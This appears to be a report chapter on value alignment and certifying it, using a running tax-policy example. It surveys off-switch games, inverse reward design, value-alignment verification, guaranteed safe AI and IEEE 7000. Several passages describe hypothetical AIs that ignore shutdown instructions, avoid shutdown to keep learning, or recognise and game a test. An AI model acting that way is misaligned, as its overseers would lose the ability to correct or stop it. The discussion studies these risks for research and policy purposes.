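*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example of Russell's. Rob, a software assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Its value to her is equally likely to be anything from -40 to 60. Booking it without asking is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks, Alice has a 60 per cent chance of approving, and the hotel is then worth 30 to her on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, more than either alternative.

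Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that asking is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, provided the person always approves beneficial actions and rejects harmful ones. Asking is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either beneficial or harmful, but the advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the hotel's value is between -10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

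Even a low error rate can remove an advantage this small. Neth points out that Rob may mishear Alice's answer. In the first case, asking remains better unless Rob mishears more than 31 per cent of answers, but in the second, an error rate of 1.2 per cent is enough for Rob to book without asking. Mistakes by the person have a similar effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its switch working only if the robot is uncertain.

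Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not fix this. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence warranted waited more readily but produced less value for its users.

The theorem also assumes a particular kind of reasoner. Neth notes that an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can rationally refuse free information, because the information might mislead it. An agent that doubts whether it will update its beliefs correctly can also rationally refuse, and exact updating is computationally intractable. In *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that people know everything the AI knows, and find that an AI may then defer less when the person is better informed.

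### The written definition as evidence

Designers usually write down an objective, and a machine can treat it as evidence of what they want rather than as an order. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind, so her reward function does not penalise lava. A robot that takes the function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

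Their method rests on one assumption, that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. If $w^*$ stands for the true reward weights and $\tilde w$ for the written ones, then

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\ \propto\ \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is the path the robot takes in that environment when it follows the written reward, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists the path's features, such as time spent on grass. The expectation is therefore the true value of the resulting behaviour. The parameter $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule inverts the formula to give a probability for each possible true reward given the written one. In an environment without lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour, so the written reward is not evidence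 for one over the other.

The robot then samples several possible rewards and chooses a path that does well under the worst of them. In simulated maps where 5 per cent of the squares were lava, it avoided the lava in simple versions of the task and in a version where it had no label for lava and saw only unfamiliar sensor readings. It did less well when a classifier had already sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same problem with worst-case scores as in the tax example, since moving the zero point changed the chosen path. In their tests, measuring rewards against typical behaviour in the training environment worked best.

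A tax office could read its own definition this way. In the hidden-wealth example, it wrote down equality of declared wealth but may have meant equality of actual wealth. Suppose it checked the definition only on cases with honest declarations, where both definitions lead to the same tax. It was then equally likely to write either one, so if the two definitions started with equal weights, they still have them. The steep tax that drives money abroad scores 0.9 for declared wealth and -0.6 for actual wealth, an average of 0.15. The best alternative scores 0.7 under both, so software that uses the expected score will choose it. The software will choose the steep tax only if the weight on declared wealth is above 0.87.

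The inference changes if the office tested a case with hidden money and still wrote "declared". Suppose $\beta$ is 3, and software that follows the actual-wealth definition would have chosen the alternative. An office that meant actual wealth would then have written "declared" 2 per cent of the time, while one that meant declared wealth would have done so 65 per cent of the time. The weight on declared wealth rises to 0.97, and the steep tax scores highest. That result is right if the office meant what it wrote, but disastrous if it failed to notice the problem.

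The method requires a record of the cases the designer considered and a realistic model of the designer's mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their own model leaves out systematic errors. They also note that a cautious robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones, and suggest that it ask the designer more questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) does this by having the designer choose among candidate rewards. For a tax office, asking the designer about hidden money would probably take less work than any of the mathematics.

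### Sampling definitions and circumstances together

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, January 2026) proposes evaluating a system by its whole distribution of outcomes. Each simulation run draws both the circumstances and the parameters of the value function at random. The evaluator reports the average result, its variance, the probability of breaking a stated limit, and the average loss in the worst few per cent of runs. A policy is admissible only if the last two figures are below thresholds an institution has chosen. The evaluator compares averages only among admissible policies.

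This would suit alignment scores well, but the paper's worked example keeps the values fixed and varies only the circumstances, so it does not test the part about values. In each of 20 steps, there is a 2 per cent chance that conditions turn permanently bad. An aggressive policy earns 1.2 per step in normal conditions, and a cautious one earns 1.0. Both lose 2 per step in bad conditions, and the aggressive policy also loses 10 when those conditions begin. The limit is a total of -40 or lower.

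Across 200,000 runs, the aggressive policy reached the limit in 7.8 per cent of cases and the cautious one in 2.0 per cent. Their average totals were 8.75 and 8.87, so two policies with similar averages can carry very different risks. But the cautious policy also had the higher average, so an evaluator who looked only at averages would also have chosen it. Duffey states, without giving figures, that changes in values can reverse a decision about admissibility.

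If the two definitions in the tax example have equal weight and B is equally likely to cooperate or defect, one run in four scores -0.474 without a tax. These are the runs in which B defects and equal totals is the right definition. The same runs score -0.375 with the flat tax and -0.286 with the incremental tax. If the office rejects any norm with more than a 10 per cent chance of scoring below -0.3, only the incremental tax is admissible.

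An evaluator should still report the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Over many rounds, B's good and bad moves average out, but a wrong definition is wrong in every round. A single figure of 25 per cent doesn't show how much of the risk will shrink with time and how much the office could remove by asking.

### When the intended value is not on the list

All these methods choose among candidate definitions that somebody has listed. If the intended value is not among them, more evidence can make a machine confident in a wrong one.

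Suppose software compares only the gap and the ratio, and is set to assume that taxpayers' answers match the right definition 80 per cent of the time. The taxpayers actually care about a minimum income. On 100 comparisons where the gap and the ratio disagree, 55 answers happen to match the ratio and 45 match the gap. Each extra match multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the ten extra matches make the odds about a million to one in favour of the ratio, even though it predicts people's answers little better than chance.

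Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how this can undo the off-switch result. An AI can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or -50, depending on a parameter that only the person knows. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the AI counts the -50 as 54. An AI with the error ignores instructions to shut down and takes the risky action whatever it learns about the parameter, because it expects either 2 or 54. This creates a 5 per cent chance of losing 50, which is an average loss of 2.5. The most anyone can gain is 2, so no way of instructing the AI makes it worth using. The earlier theorems do not apply because they assume that the AI's beliefs about the objective are correct.

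Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on an AI alignment website, considers an AI that is unsure which of several objectives is right and believes that people know. In a case with two possible objectives, the AI's best compromise would achieve 0.4 under either, while people left to themselves would achieve 0.6 under the right one. If those were the only options, the AI should accept shutdown. But it could achieve 0.9 by avoiding shutdown and studying people until it knows which objective is right. A capable AI can foresee this from the start, so its present uncertainty gives it no lasting reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated part of this when they noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

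Making the AI believe that it can never learn the answer does not help because, as Russell noted, uncertainty that no evidence can reduce does not affect what a machine does. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger of omitting a candidate value definition with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and would ask, but no answer could stop it from making paperclips.

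### Replies to the objection

Defenders of assistance games reply that the problem is the list of candidate objectives, not deference. If the right objective is on the list and the AI interprets people correctly, an AI that has learned everything and declines to shut down is doing what people want, much as a good parent ignores some of a toddler's demands. The argument holds under those conditions, but people want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made a mistake, which those conditions rule out.

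A longer list of candidate value definitions reduces the risk of leaving out the right one. Carey objects that reasoning over every possible value function is intractable, and that any approximation has to be free of serious errors. A tax office has an easier task because it can quickly add a minimum income and a measure of polarisation to its indices. Adding a candidate that depends on something nobody records, such as money held abroad, is much harder.

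A machine can also check whether its best candidate fits the evidence. In the example of the 100 comparisons, a correct definition should have matched about 80 answers, give or take 4. Only 55 matches is overwhelming evidence that something is missing, even though the odds between the two candidates look decisive. Carey describes a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which an AI follows instructions for a trial period and keeps deferring if its model has predicted those instructions badly. He replies that this check would miss a bug that makes the AI treat a good action and a bad one as the same action. The AI would predict the person's choices perfectly and then perform the bad action. Software that records only declared wealth has the same problem.

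Carey therefore wants a shutdown mechanism that does not depend on the AI's beliefs about values, ideally a module small enough for engineers to verify. In his example, an AI that always obeys the shutdown instruction restores an expected value of 0.9, because the person can ask for the safe action and switch the AI off if it disobeys. The problem returns if the AI can avoid situations in which the switch works. Rewarding the AI for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this either. If the reward is large, the AI shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward only compensates the AI for being shut down, even a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the AI avoid it.

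A tax office already has most of what Carey asks for if its software can only recommend taxes, not enact them, because the software then has no switch to disable. The danger is that officials stop asking taxpayers once the software reports odds of a million to one. They should keep showing people the societies that the recommended taxes produce, even when a tax scores well under every candidate value definition.

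## Stating and judging a certificate of value alignment

When officials propose a tax because it scores well on value alignment, someone who did not write the software, such as a council or an auditor, usually has to approve it. They need a certificate, which is a statement that the tax meets a specified requirement, with the evidence and conditions. What an alignment score can contribute to that certificate depends on an old distinction in engineering.

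### Building the system right and building the right system

Engineers verify a system by showing that it meets its specification, and validate it by showing that the specification is what people wanted. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) express verification as "Did I build the system right?" and validation as "Did I build the right system?"

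A verification theorem has the general form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". A verified system can still do harm because $\phi$ is false in the real world or because $\psi$ is wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will dump the same dirt and clean it up repeatedly. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Nobody can verify the specification itself, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

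An alignment score is evidence for verification. Here $\phi$ describes the simulated population, and $\psi$ might require a score of at least 0.9 under the written definition. Even a proof that the score was exactly 0.95 would not show that $\psi$ was the right requirement.

The tax that drives money abroad has both problems. People stop declaring their wealth honestly, so $\phi$ is false, and $\psi$ refers only to declared wealth. Evidence for validation has to come from testing the definition, for example by asking people to judge the resulting society. A certificate should report this evidence separately from the score.

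### A driving test for values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for the equivalent of a driving test, a few questions that show whether an agent's choices suit a particular person. If $R$ is the person's reward function, an agent with policy $\pi'$ is $\epsilon$-aligned when

$$V^*_R(s)-V^{\pi'}_R(s)\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every state } s$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the most any policy can achieve from state $s$ by the person's standards, and $V^{\pi'}_R(s)$ is what the agent achieves. The agent's regret is therefore at most $\epsilon$ from any starting state, and alignment is exact when $\epsilon$ is zero.

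An agent is aligned with a person if every policy that is best for the agent is also best for the person. Their reward functions do not have to be the same. An agent that is indifferent to everything fails this test, because every policy is best by its standards, including those that are not best for the person.

In one example, a robot crosses an island. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 point for each ordinary square it visits and 50 for each water square. A tester needs only two questions to certify any rational robot on this map. The first is whether it prefers reaching the goal to visiting more ordinary squares, and the second is whether it prefers ordinary squares to water.

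The test needs so few questions because Brown and colleagues assume the robot maximises a weighted sum of the same features the person cares about. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights. The tester works out which weights would lead to the person's best choices everywhere on the map, and picks questions that only a robot with such weights would answer correctly.

A pass applies only to the environment the test was designed for. Suppose a robot gives each water square a penalty of 5, where the person would give it 50. If a detour around the water adds four ordinary squares, the robot takes it, as the person would. On another island, where the detour adds ten squares, the robot goes through the water, although the person would still take the detour. Brown and colleagues prove that two test environments can cover every environment with the same states and rewards, but only if the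 tester can design those two freely and see everything the robot would do in them.

If the tester can only watch what the robot does, exact certification is impossible, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same state. The rationality assumption rules out a robot that recognises the test and gives the answers the tester wants.

Most people cannot write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues ask them to compare pairs of trajectories. The researchers then estimate the rewards from the answers and build a test from the pairs where the difference is large enough to matter. They tried this in a driving simulator. With a simulated person whose true rewards they knew, the best tests were 100 per cent accurate, and one used only six questions, selected from 100 comparisons. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72 per cent. This is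 only one pilot, but it suggests that a test built from real answers needs a stated error rate.

A tax office could test its software this way by having residents and the software rank the same pairs of simulated societies. If the software prefers a society that residents reject, the office has found a mismatch without inspecting the formula. The test provides some evidence for validation, because the standard is people's own judgement instead of a reward function that somebody wrote for them.

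### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose certificates for AI systems in general, including very capable ones. They divide the work into three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

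For a tax, these correspond to the simulated society, the value definition with a required score, and the program that calculates the score.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Verifiers range from Level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, a proof that people can read and check. Specifications range from Level 0 to Level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. A formula such as $1-2G$ is at about Level 3, which covers hand-written specifications of limited properties.

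The framework has a simple correction for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step, a property proved in the model holds in reality with a probability of at least $0.99^{10}$, or about 90 per cent, over ten steps. Over 100 steps, this lower bound falls to about 37 per cent. No similar correction exists for a wrong specification. The verifier can check several specifications, but this helps only if one of them is right.

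Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are difficult. Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. Either way, people would disagree about borderline cases of harm.

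*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the Alignment Forum, is much more pessimistic. It argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require a complete definition of harm and a simulation of the human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Misinformation may be impossible to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

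One commenter objects that the post attacks the most ambitious claims and ignores narrower ones. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The objection is fair, but such a guarantee covers only the listed pathogens, and a new one could be just as dangerous. The manufacturer should therefore certify that the machine cannot make the listed pathogens, and avoid calling it "harmless".

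*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a popular software-testing library, argues that the three-part scheme only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes them explicit. Having the assumptions stated is a good reason for an auditor to want a certificate in this form, even if the guarantee turns out to be weak.

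### Cheaper proofs and the remaining difficulty

Work since then has mostly made verification easier. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that people can analyse formally, so that an agent can detect when its behaviour departs from the specification. This would help when $\phi$ is wrong, but somebody would still have to supply $\psi$.

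Even the translation from ordinary language into a formal specification is unreliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents, reports that translations usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning, so a proof based on such a translation "risks false assurance". *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because they typically have no mathematical form. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that these techniques cannot yet provide strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.

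The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds a programme based on guaranteed safe AI, has made the largest change of direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme dropped its plan for a dedicated machine-learning team because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The agency moved £18 million into tools for modelling and verification.

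In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore also funds ways to help people express what they want, find hidden assumptions and combine conflicting preferences. It aims for specifications close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection, which is nearly the definition of an intended value. Ammann also reports that an early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely.

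### IEEE 7000 and the record behind a definition

IEEE 7000, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, already gives engineers a standard procedure for deciding which values a system should serve. It is a process standard, so it sets out what an organisation should do and record but does not specify the resulting product. IEEE (2021) lists it as active.

*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains the process. Both authors belonged to the working group that wrote the standard, and Spiekermann was its vice-chair. The project team and a broad group of stakeholders assume that the planned system will be widely used, and ask what benefits and harms it would bring, how it would affect people's character in the long run, and which of their own principles it would threaten. In three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average.

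Starting with a ready-made list of principles can bias which ethical issues people identify. Students in Vienna analysed a system that tracks customers inside a fashion shop for older people. One group first read a list of principles that included privacy, and named privacy as the main ethical issue. Another group visited the shop and talked to the customers, who cared most about getting help quickly and were willing to share their location in return.

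The team then groups related values into clusters and uses law and philosophy to fill in what stakeholders missed. Managers and stakeholder representatives rank the clusters, considering legal obligations, so privacy may move back up the list. For each aspect of a value, the team writes a requirement, identifies what could prevent the system from meeting it, and designs a control against each threat. A numbered chain in a document called the Value Register links every control to the value it serves.

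A chain for the tax scheme might look like this:

1. Core value: equality.
2. Aspect of the value: nobody becomes richer than others by evading tax.
3. Requirement: the share of evaders in the richest fifth is no higher than their share of the population.
4. Threat: people hide money in foreign accounts.
5. Control: the tax office compares declarations with foreign bank records.

This record would have helped in the hidden-wealth example, because the team has to ask how each requirement could fail. An auditor can also use it to find the reason behind a formula. Spiekermann and Winkler report that teams find ten times as many potential harms with this process as with ordinary development. That figure comes from case studies by the method's developers, and finding more harms does not mean the team ranked them well.

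Conformity with IEEE 7000 shows that an organisation carried out and recorded this process, but not that the resulting requirements express what people meant. The standard, published internationally as ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022), leaves the choice of values to project teams, stakeholders and managers, and warns that using it "cannot guarantee" an ethical system. It gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness, so a team could conform and still choose a poor formula. It is also less suitable for general-purpose products whose context of use is unknown. Its opening notices add that complying with an IEEE standard does not amount to complying with the law.

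### A model certificate for the tax scheme

Suppose a town wants to adopt the norms that scored best for equality in Montes and Sierra's tax study. The norms, population and scores below come from that study, but the council's approval and the test with residents are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In simulation, these norms give an average equality grade of 0.95, compared with 0.34 without taxes or fines. |
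| Norms | Tax rates between 20 and 35 per cent for five wealth groups, nearly even redistribution, a 44 per cent chance of catching an evader and a 61 per cent fine. An annex lists all twelve parameters. |
| Value definition | $1-2G$, where $G$ is the Gini index of individual wealth. |
| Simulated population | 200 people with random starting wealth between 0 and 100. Ten always try to evade tax, 190 always pay, and nobody changes their behaviour. The tax fund grows by 5 per cent each round. |
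| Horizon | The state after ten rounds. |
| Sampling error | 500 paths for each set of norms, with a standard error of at most 0.045 per score. |
| Approval of the definition | The town council, for this tax only, for two years. |
| Tests of the definition | Sixty residents compared 40 pairs of simulated societies without seeing the formula. It matched the majority on 34 pairs. In all six mismatches, residents rejected the society with the higher score because evaders were at the top. |
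| Definition error tolerated | The norms rank above having no taxes if the definition's error is below 0.24 in every reachable state. |
| Values left out | Fairness, on which the norms score -0.28, with most evaders becoming the richest people in the society. Nobody has assessed privacy or willingness to work. |

The 0.24 comes from subtracting two standard errors (0.126) from the norms' lead of 0.61, to allow for sampling, and halving the result. The residents' test does not establish that the error is this small, because it measures only how often the formula agrees with people, not how far it is from their view when it disagrees with them.

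The claim names one value and one definition, and mentions the simulation. The town should not shorten it to "value-aligned". *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment vary widely, are often shallow and are sometimes missing altogether, so two readers could take "value-aligned" to mean quite different things.

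### A reviewer's questions

A reviewer should begin with what the certificate covers and who agreed to it, and leave the precision of the score until later.

| Question | Finding that should stop approval |
|---|---|
| 1. Which norms, value and definition does the certificate cover? | The claim is only that the system is "aligned", or the town plans to adopt different norms from those it simulated. |
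| 2. Who approved the definition, and for what use? | Only the designers approved it, or the approval was for another purpose. |
| 3. What do the people affected think of the societies that score well? | Nobody asked them, or they reject such societies for a reason the definition ignores. |
| 4. What happens to the values left out? | The approving body has not seen the results, or one of these values falls below the minimum it has set. |
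| 5. How might people respond to the norms in ways the simulation omits? | A likely response would lead to states in which nobody has tested the definition. |
| 6. What evidence is independent of the records behind the score? | There is none, so false records would go unnoticed. |
| 7. Is the lead over the alternatives larger than the likely errors? | Sampling error, or an error in the definition of a plausible size, could account for the lead. |
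| 8. Would another plausible definition change the choice? | It would, and the approving body has not decided between the definitions. |
| 9. Could the town notice a failure and reverse it in time? | Serious harm could occur before anyone was able to act. |

The model certificate passes the first two questions and fails the third. It reports a match on 34 of 40 pairs, or 85 per cent, but residents rejected the other six because evaders were at the top, and the proposed norms produce that kind of society. The reviewer should stop at the third question, however high the score is.

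The town could instead propose the norms that score 0.71 for equality and 0.88 for fairness. They score 0.37 higher on equality than having no taxes does, so after the same allowance for sampling, that lead would survive an error of about 0.12 in the definition of equality. Residents would have to judge the new societies too, since the fairness formula does not measure what happens to honest people who are poor.

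### When to reassess

Approval should end when its conditions no longer hold. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) explains that a match between norms and values may be temporary because people join and leave a system, their values change, and new technology or regulation changes the norms.

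Ajmeri and colleagues suggest watching for rule-breaking, formal challenges to the rules and loss of trust in institutions. One violation may mean nothing, but a pattern suggests that the norms no longer fit. High compliance does not prove that they fit, because people may comply only out of fear of punishment. Nobody has yet worked out how much misalignment should trigger a revision, and revising norms too often leaves people unable to coordinate around them.

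The town therefore has to set its own triggers, and it should do so before the tax takes effect, when nobody yet has a result to defend. It could reopen the assessment if any of these things happen:

- Evasion rises above 10 per cent, twice the rate in the simulation.
- Bank records show a Gini index more than 0.05 above the one calculated from declarations.
- Many people move into or out of the town, or a new law changes what counts as wealth.
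- Appeals against the tax double within a year, or a survey shows a clear fall in trust.
- Residents who judge the actual results no longer agree with the definition.
- The town changes any of the norms or the software that recommends them.

The thresholds are only examples, but each trigger relates to part of the certificate. The first two check the assumptions about behaviour and records. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend similar checks for self-driving cars, in which monitors detect when the world model's assumptions fail and a simpler backup system takes over. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes such monitoring as the most mature method for language-model agents, but its guarantees cover only one step or a short period.

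Appeals, trust and residents' judgements can reveal a problem with the definition even when every assumption in the simulation still holds. Under IEEE 7000, unexpected values that appear during use can also prompt a new analysis. The town also needs a backup, such as the previous tax, to restore while the council decides whether to change the norms or the definition.
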